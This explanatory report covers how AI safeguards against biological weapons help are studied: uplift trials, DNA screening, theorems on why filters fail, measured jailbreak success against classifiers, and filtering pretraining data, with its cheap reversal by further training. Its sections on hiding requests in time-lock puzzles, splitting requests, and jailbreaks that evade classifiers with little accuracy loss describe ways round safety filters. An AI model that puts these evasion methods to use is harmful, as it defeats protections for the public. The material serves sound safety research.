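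In a trial of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic gave people with biology PhDs but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. According to the model's system card, the 12 people who used a version of Mythos Preview without refusal training made 4.3 of these errors on average, while the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, but nobody produced a plan that would have worked.

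A plan with four fatal errors fails just as surely as one with seven, unless someone corrects it. Suppose a trained person notices and fixes each error with probability 0.5. The chance of fixing all of them is then

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8% with seven errors, and 0.5⁴ ≈ 6.3% with four

so the better model makes success eight times as likely. For a novice who notices one error in ten, the chance is 0.01% even with four. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same improvement in a model could matter a great deal to an expert and hardly at all to a beginner.

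More than a dozen specialists also questioned Mythos Preview directly. Their median rating for its help was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time, and none of them gave it a 4. They criticized its overconfidence and its tendency to suggest needlessly complicated plans. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons.

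Uplift also varies by type of weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study, apparently the one that led the company to strengthen its radiological filters. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Some planned an attack with a model from the start, while others first planned without one and then revised their plans with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Only the radiological plans showed confirmed material uplift.

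These studies all assess only written plans. No published trial seems to compare trained people working in a laboratory with and without a model, which would be the most direct evidence on the five cases.

### Barriers beyond the chatbot

A dangerous answer does no harm until someone turns it into physical material, so some experts would put more effort into controlling materials and research. The physician Céline Gounder argues that the five cases expose gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research, and that no law requires the kind of blocking Anthropic did voluntarily (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*).

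Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and may also check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from Claude, an unfiltered model or a textbook. OpenAI also calls for better screening as part of a wider defence. There is some evidence that screening can work against capable models. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could not reliably design DNA that both escaped screening and assembled correctly.

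However, screening would probably have made little difference in the bird flu case, because the research group seemed to already have virus samples. A state laboratory may also be able to make its own DNA. A US law on risky research would not directly bind scientists abroad, and at least four of the five cases came from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

Better evidence on uplift would help governments decide how much to invest in each barrier, but a gain in skill doesn't necessarily bring a proportional rise in attacks. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new laboratory trial in which models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past attacks and expert estimates to try to work out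 more systematically how uplift affects risk, and notes that experts still disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers.

The case for keeping filters is that they fail for different reasons than the other barriers do. Two classifiers may miss the same request, but a chatbot misinterpreting a question doesn't cause a DNA supplier to miss a dangerous order. A filter can also serve as an alarm, as when the blocked grant application led Anthropic to a platform serving dozens of researchers that it might not have found otherwise.

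That platform also showed the limits of one company's efforts, because its operator sent the blocked questions to a competitor. Andrew Weber, of the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed Anthropic's findings before their release and called the cases "chilling", according to The New York Times. Greg Casar, a US congressman, complained to Common Dreams that the country is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". A law requiring every developer to screen such requests would make it harder to switch to a more permissive service, but it could not affect models that people have already downloaded.

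## Proofs that a filter cannot catch every harmful exchange

Filters in the earlier cases missed some harmful requests, and developers usually responded by building better filters. Two groups of computer scientists argue that even better filters will still miss some. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge what a text means, and that users can assemble harmful results from harmless replies. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, a filter with much less computing power than the model can't separate all harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both results depend on assumptions that fit some real filters better than others.

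### Why no program can judge every program

Glukhov and colleagues call filtering "censorship". A company chooses a set of permitted texts, and the filter passes those and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. The rule for what is permitted is syntactic if it depends only on a text's form, as a word list does, and semantic if it depends on what the text means or would do.

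A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly after a finite number of steps. The first result concerns a model that writes computer programs and a filter that must block the harmful ones. It follows from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave in a particular way, as long as some programs behave that way and others don't.

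If a perfect checker for harmful programs existed, it could be used to determine whether any program will eventually finish. For any program A, we could write a new one that simulates A and then, if A finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when A finishes, so the checker's answer for it would also settle whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, we could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

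This result is about computer programs that might run forever, and a weapon recipe isn't one, so it has little bearing on weapon requests. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, extend it to written instructions, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that their theorem does not cover human readers.

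They also show that if a model can produce every finite text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable. For an undecidable rule, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts.

Real models have a maximum reply length, so they can produce only a finite number of replies. A complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10³⁰⁰⁰ replies of 600 tokens, so nobody could write such a list. A shorter rule might do the same job, but the theorem gives no way to find it. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

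### When any reply could be a code

Their second theorem does apply to replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can write its reply in any reversible code the user requests. It also assumes that a coded version of a forbidden text is forbidden too if the recipient can decode it. The filter receives only the reply and has no information about which codes the user knows. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit either every reply or none.

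Suppose the filter permits "The cake is ready" and forbids some dangerous instruction. Some code turns the instruction into that sentence. The user might know the code, so the filter has to block the sentence. The same argument applies to every other permitted reply.

The logic is sound, but no company would adopt the standard, which forbids a sentence merely because someone might have given it a secret meaning. A code that turns a long instruction into a short remark about cake must itself contain the instruction, so a user who had the code would already have the answer. More general codes avoid this problem, but they often produce strange-looking text that a filter can block without decoding it.

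The theorem also covers only filters that read the reply alone. Glukhov and colleagues say it would not apply to a filter that reads both the request and the reply, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The user normally has to explain the code somewhere in the conversation, and such a filter can read the explanation.

### Harmful wholes made of harmless parts

A user can also ask for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and then combine them. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions also appear in ordinary programs. A filter that judges one exchange at a time may correctly permit every reply and still fail to prevent the harmful result.

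Even if a filter permitted only two different replies, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1, so a capable enough model could in principle spell out any forbidden text one bit at a time. The theory does not account for how long this would take. An answer of 1,000 words has about 6,000 characters, so at 8 bits per character the user would have to send 48,000 requests. A company that reviews whole accounts would have many chances to notice.

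The more serious limitation is that the user has to know how the parts fit together. A filter that permits every letter of the alphabet permits the parts of every written recipe, but nobody can learn a recipe from the alphabet. Splitting up a request is most useful to someone who understands the overall plan but lacks a few pieces, and a trained biologist is much more likely than a novice to be in that position.

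This is probably the most practical of the three arguments, because it doesn't depend on codes or unlimited computing power. A better classifier for single exchanges wouldn't solve the problem. Reviewing an account's history can help, although a patient user could spread the questions over several accounts or companies.

### Locking a request inside a puzzle

Ball and colleagues start from the fact that companies want filters to be much cheaper to run than the models they protect. In their main theorem, the filter's developers can test the model as much as they like, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. The filter must let through nearly all prompts from a "benign" source, a simple language model that imitates ordinary users and writes a wide variety of prompts.

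The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These can be made quickly, but nobody can solve them quickly, even with many computers working in parallel. Under these assumptions, for any source of benign prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts that work on it. Any filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish these harmful prompts from the benign ones.

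The best-known time-lock puzzle, from 1996, uses repeated squaring. In a small example, you start with 2, square it, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, then repeat these steps on each new remainder. The first four results are 4, 16, 25 and 31. When the divisor is hundreds of digits long, the only known way to find the result of a billion squarings is to do them one after another.

The person who made the puzzle has a shortcut, because they built the divisor by multiplying two prime numbers. Knowing that 33 is 3 × 11, they can work out that 1,000 squarings leave the same remainder as 2¹⁶ does, and that this remainder is 31. Anyone can factor 33, but factoring a large enough number is believed to be impractical. The published version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), notes that a quantum computer could break this puzzle,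 but that researchers have proposed others it might not break.

In the proof, a harmful request is encrypted, and the key is the puzzle's solution. To anyone without time to solve the puzzle, the encrypted request looks like random numbers. A language model uses random numbers to choose among plausible next words, so the benign source can use the encrypted request instead and still write an ordinary-looking prompt. The model in the theorem recovers the encrypted request from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

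### What the theorem requires of the model

The proof depends on a model that looks for such puzzles and obeys what it finds inside. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that a filter imposed from outside, for example by a regulator who can't inspect the model, would have to work for every model, so a single exception proves that no such filter exists. They add that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, as in 2016, when a thief used a flaw in Ethereum software to take more than $60 million.

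This is a good argument against relying on one universal filter for models that nobody has inspected. It is a weaker argument against a company filtering its own model, because the company can test how the model behaves and retrain it if necessary.

A second theorem covers filters that read the model's replies, even filters with more computing power than the model. But it assumes that recognizing the harm takes far more computation than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Harm is usually fairly easy to recognize in a plainly written weapon recipe, but it may not be in a protein sequence. Most of the language models that Quan and colleagues tested overlooked nearly all the threatening sequences.

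The published paper also includes a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them, and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts in five simple ways, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%, and ShieldGemma between 78% and 92%. These results show that two small filters from 2024 were weak. However, developers can train a filter to recognize simple disguises, while the theorem is about disguises that no fast filter could learn to recognize.

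### How large the gap has to be

In the formal theorem, a filter is "much faster" than the model if it does fewer than about t^ε steps of computation, where t is roughly the number of steps the model can do and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If t were a trillion and ε were 0.5, the theorem would cover filters that do fewer than about a million steps, or a millionth of the model's work. It wouldn't rule out a filter a tenth of the model's size, which would do about 100 billion steps. The proof doesn't give a value for ε, so nobody can use it to calculate how large a safe filter must be.

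The result therefore applies most strongly to very small filters that read only text. Real filters are generally smaller than the models they protect, though often not by such a large factor. For example, Anthropic built one of its exchange classifiers from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used it to protect the much more capable Claude Opus 4.

Activation probes need even less computation, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they read the model's internal signals. If a model unlocks a hidden request, the request has to pass through its activations before the model can act on it. By then the model has done the heavy computation, and a probe might detect the result. Nobody has proved that a probe always would. Glukhov and colleagues also leave such methods out of their analysis, and they expect guarantees for them to be hard to establish.

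The main theorem also does not cover a text filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that developers would then have to make the filter trustworthy, and could use it in place of the original model. The objection is weaker for a filter that only produces a score, because it has far fewer ways to cause harm than a chatbot. Running such a powerful filter on every exchange would still be expensive.

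The published paper concludes that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that making a filter much weaker than the model creates a vulnerability that better training data can't always fix, and it doesn't establish how a company should divide its budget.

### Worst cases and ordinary failure rates

Neither paper's theorems show how often a filter will fail. Amer and colleagues illustrate this with a finite set of texts that covers 99.9999% of what a model writes in practice. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in this set would never let a harmful reply through, and would wrongly block fewer than one reply in a million. No general method can build such a filter for every such set, but the filter exists even when the rule is undecidable, so proving that no filter can be perfect doesn't set a minimum on the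 average error.

A low average error can still be costly, because attackers look for the exceptions. Suppose a share α of exchanges come from attackers, an attacker gets a harmful answer past the filter with probability σ, and each such answer causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per exchange is then at least

α × σ × λ

If α is one in 100 million, σ is 1% and λ is $10 billion, the filter fails in this way only once in 10 billion exchanges, but the expected loss is $1 per exchange. These figures are invented, and $10 billion is far too high for a typical leaked answer, since very few would lead to an attack. But they show why a company can't judge its safety from the average error alone.

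Amer and colleagues recommend that rules for filters state what error rate is tolerated, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. They also point out that software can perfectly enforce a ban on a named action if it can see and block every action. A company could therefore stop an AI agent from ordering any DNA. If the agent may order harmless DNA, something has to judge whether each sequence is harmful, and the same limits on filters apply.

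### What disguise costs the attacker

Getting past a filter helps an attacker only if the model still answers well. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with two disguised formats of a kind that could get past Anthropic's first classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. With one format its accuracy fell to 32.3%, and with the other to 49%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first format removed most of the model's advantage over chance. But the large difference between the two results suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

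Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax", a term from Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to measure on real weapon requests, because few people can judge the answers. They therefore made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared these with the original model's answers:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

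Some jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy by as much as 92%, but others barely reduced it, which is further evidence that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact.

The newest evidence suggests that stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless questions about biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason for as long as possible. This is partly because stronger models are better at reading disguised text. For example, Opus 4.5 could decode some formats that Haiku 4.5 could not.

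That finding makes the gap in computing power relevant again, because Anthropic built one of its main classifiers from Haiku 4.5. A strong model may interpret a disguised request that its filter can't. But a filter can learn to block text because it looks disguised, and most of the 28 jailbreaks failed against Anthropic's current classifiers. The prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof are harder to stop because they look completely ordinary.

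The 7.7% average therefore includes many jailbreaks that would never have reached the model. Some of the more elaborate disguises got between 52% and 92% of harmful requests past the classifier, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The important exception is the automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, which got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier on three Claude models, with an accuracy loss below 5%. On Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, the loss was about 2%. The technique leaves the question readable, so the model has nothing to decode.

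Small losses at each step add up over a long project, as in the 50-step example from Anthropic's researchers. The table uses an invented ten-step project in which an undisguised model gets each step right 90% of the time.

| Accuracy lost to the jailbreak | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| 2% | 88% | 28% |
| 7.7% | 83% | 16% |
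| 33.1% | 60% | 0.6% |

Like that example, the table leaves out retries, so it overstates the protection. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests, accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how much disguising requests worsens the help a model gives with a whole project.

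Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. They advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe. This seems right, since an attacker needs only one working method that causes little loss, and at least one already exists.

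## Deep Ignorance, a model trained without the dangerous texts

A company's filters protect a model only while the company runs it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter along with the weights, but nobody has to install it. Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they're out. It also can't see how people use an open model, and a safer version helps only if users switch to it.

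The problem grows as open-weight models improve. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that these models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that without better safeguards, open models might keep spreading the dual-use abilities of the best models within a few months of those models' release.

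O'Brien's team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They removed dangerous texts from the training data so that the model would learn less information that it would later have to withhold.

### Sorting 410 million documents

Unlike the filters in the earlier cases, which screen conversations, a data filter screens documents before pretraining and does not run once the model is finished. The Deep Ignorance researchers wanted to remove the knowledge behind the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. That knowledge is a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, so they could publish most of their work.

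The first stage of filtering used a word list. A language model extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained, and software searched every document for them. About 92% of the main training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. It contained terms as broad as "bioinformatics". More than a third of the test documents were on the unwanted subjects, a far higher share than on the web, so most of what the list flags in practice must be harmless.

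The second stage was a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which checked only the documents the list had flagged. The researchers set its threshold at about 0.01, so even a low score was enough to remove a document. In the last part of pretraining, which used more scientific text, the list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, and a threshold of 0.5 would have reduced it to 2.0%.

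Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, so the added cost was

2.62 × 10²⁰ / 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83%

Filtering the training data takes little compute because, as in Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the more compute-intensive check reads only a small part of the material. A developer also does this filtering only once, whereas a filter on conversations adds computation to every exchange.

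### What the models knew afterwards

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their training data, so the filter almost certainly caused any large difference between them.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions in the original WMDP test, so the researchers used two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the options alone. The other compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

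| Training data | Strict multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU, a general exam | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, plus classifier in the last part | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, describes the best results as near chance. That is fair for the answers scored separately. On the multiple-choice version, however, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18 points and the model in the third row beat it by 9, half as much. The researchers suspect their models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which may account for some of those 9 points.

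The models' general abilities hardly changed, even though the word list removed nearly a tenth of the documents. EleutherAI concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. But even the unfiltered model got fewer than half of the MMLU questions right. Tests on such a weak model can't show whether filtering would damage a stronger model's knowledge of advanced biology.

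The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the removed papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added the altered papers to the training data. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions instead of lowering them. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### How long the ignorance lasted

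Safeguards added after pretraining usually disappear within a few hundred steps of further training. To see whether the effect of filtering the pretraining data lasts longer, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of paper they had removed. The filtered models learned some of the biology but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one at the end.

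For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a model so that its activations become scrambled when it processes text on a forbidden subject. The protection failed after a little of the same training. It also failed after training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. Many users train open models further for ordinary reasons, and they could remove circuit breaking without meaning to.

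Stephen Casper, a lead author, said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", according to the University of Oxford (2025). That claim is too strong, because the model's scores rose with further training.

The amount of training was also small in absolute terms, as the paper acknowledges, at 0.055% of the tokens used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would now cost about $50 in computing for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

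Collecting the data may be the harder part. The WMDP papers and questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a good collection. They expect truly dangerous material to be even harder to collect, although nobody has measured how good a collection would have to be.

However, only one person has to do this work, because, as Tse and colleagues note, a single altered copy can spread to many users. The protection therefore depends on how hard the work is for the most capable person willing to share the result, since everyone else can download it for free.

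A newer method makes the knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical texts as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones, and also trained the model during pretraining to get worse at predicting them. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but a twentyfold increase would raise a $50 cost to only $1,000.

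### When the answer is in front of the model

Filtering the training data limits what a model learns, but the model can still use most of the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of removed papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. A user who pastes in a paper, or a search tool that finds one, can therefore supply much of what the filter removed.

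Deep Ignorance points out that a person who can search for the material doesn't need the model to find it. This is only partly reassuring, because in the trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks, much of the models' help seemed to come from finding and combining published information, and a filtered model with a search tool could presumably still do that.

An outside filter can help with this weakness. Anthropic's classifiers already check attached files and search results, so on a company's own service, such classifiers could stop an exchange in which the model uses a dangerous paper. The data filter in turn helps when the outside filter fails, because a jailbreak can't make a model recall what it never learned.

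Suppose an outside filter misses 5% of harmful requests. If the model behind it gives a useful answer 80% of the time when it has learned the subject and 20% of the time when it hasn't, data filtering reduces the share of harmful requests that succeed from

0.05 × 0.80 = 4% to 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%

If the attacker can supply the missing paper, the share returns to nearly 4% unless the outside filter recognizes the paper. These figures are invented, but they show why each method is more useful when combined with the other.

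Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no outside filter. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking instead, which stopped models from using the summaries. But when they both trained the models further and put a summary in the prompt, every defence they tested failed, including data filtering combined with circuit breaking.

The same weakness could be useful for closed models. A company could train a model without dual-use biology and keep that material in a database that the model may consult only for trusted users. Vetted virologists would get full answers, while anyone else who jailbroke the model could extract less.

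### Filtering at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about CBRN weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without it. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing gives 25%, the researchers report this as a reduction of a third:

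(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The fall is probably real, since the margin of error on each score was only 0.4 points. But the unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the experiment is weak evidence about filtering a strong model. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code and harmless science did not fall significantly.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a data filter in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best of six classifiers on test documents, but it was too expensive to run on all the data. When the researchers used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A language model had written the test documents, which were probably too different from real web pages to show how well the filter would work.

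OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then trained gpt-oss further, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at threat-related biology tasks. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models.

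This was a more realistic test than WMDP, but it can't show what the data filter contributed, because OpenAI reports no unfiltered version for comparison. The filter didn't remove everything of concern, since gpt-oss-120b's replies in the toxin-design test scored as harmful far more often than the typical model's.

Outsiders know little about what other companies do. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, said of the large companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025)). Filtering still varies between companies. Reflection reports that the data filter for its Beam model, described in November 2026, covered personal information and sexual content, and that filters for individual harms will come later.

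Data filtering is more common in specialized biology models, which developers usually release openly. The makers of the genome model Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3-open left many viruses out of the training data. Developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

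### Whether it holds as models grow

The newest experiments suggest that data filtering has a larger effect on larger models. In experiments with medicine, Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction in computation. When asked about medicine, one filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

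Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that read protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest size to the largest, agreement rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones.

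So the gap widened with size, but the filtered models also improved. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much help the model could give in absolute terms, because a filter could look increasingly effective compared with an unfiltered model while the filtered model slowly became dangerous.

Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model, and the sequences are mostly public. The computation needed rose faster than model size. The 3-billion-parameter model needed at least 350 times as much as the 35-million-parameter one, though it was about 86 times as large. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle to retraining much larger models. Rathi and Radford's results are less encouraging, because their larger models needed less retraining as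 a share of the original training.

Another worry is that a capable model could work out what the filter removed. A reader commenting on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* objected that a model might derive dangerous instructions from general science if someone described the goal in neutral terms. *Connecting the Dots* showed a simple form of this, in which GPT-3.5 identified hidden cities from scattered distances. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that passed a filter.

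The protein experiments offer some evidence both for and against the idea that a model can make up for filtered data. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models had not readily compensated with what they had learned about the others. But further training on data the filter had allowed closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

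This evidence doesn't settle the question for the strongest models. *Deep Ignorance* used models that had not been trained to hold a conversation, and the other language models whose size is public were smaller. A model that can reason for hours and has proved famous theorems might reconstruct a missing method that a small model could not. But the missing part might also be a laboratory result that reasoning cannot supply.

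O'Brien thinks strict filtering could help for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. His view deserves a lot of weight because he is the most favourable study's lead author, although it is a forecast and not a result.

### Useful biology and safety that stays in the weights

The main argument for data filtering is that it still works when every other safeguard is gone. If a user removes a filtered model's refusals, the model will answer, but it has less dangerous information to draw on. Filtering helps most against people with little skill and no collection of papers. It does much less against trained biologists, who can supply the missing material and recognize a wrong answer.

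The main argument against filtering training data is that the removed texts are useful. A vaccine researcher needs much of the same virology as an attacker, and a data filter removes it for both. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filters mostly damaged models' knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford used a more precise method, but removing medicine still made their models slightly worse at biology. The damage could be greater with real weapons knowledge, because the boundary between it and useful science is harder to draw. O'Brien and colleagues did not have to draw that boundary because they used the WMDP papers as their target.

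This loss matters less if users can easily reverse it. If $50 or $80 of computing restores a model's knowledge of a subject, a vaccine laboratory can restore it too, and could get the papers more easily than an attacker. A data filter that is cheaper to undo therefore hinders honest scientists less, but it also gives everyone else less protection.

Developers may be able to offer different versions of a model to different users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method meant to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of a model, so that the developer can remove that part before release. In July 2026, Anthropic described a related method, GRAM, which puts dual-use knowledge in separate modules that the company can switch on or off. A company could then give vetted biologists the whole model and publish only the reduced one. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested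 it at the scale of the leading models. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

Data filtering is a useful extra layer of protection for a company that keeps its weights private, if the model loses little knowledge of biology. Because such a company can correct a mistake later and one that publishes its weights can't, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models act on signs of dangerous ability earlier than developers of closed models do. If tests show that a filtered model could still give serious help with a weapon after cheap retraining, the only reliable safeguard is to withhold the weights.
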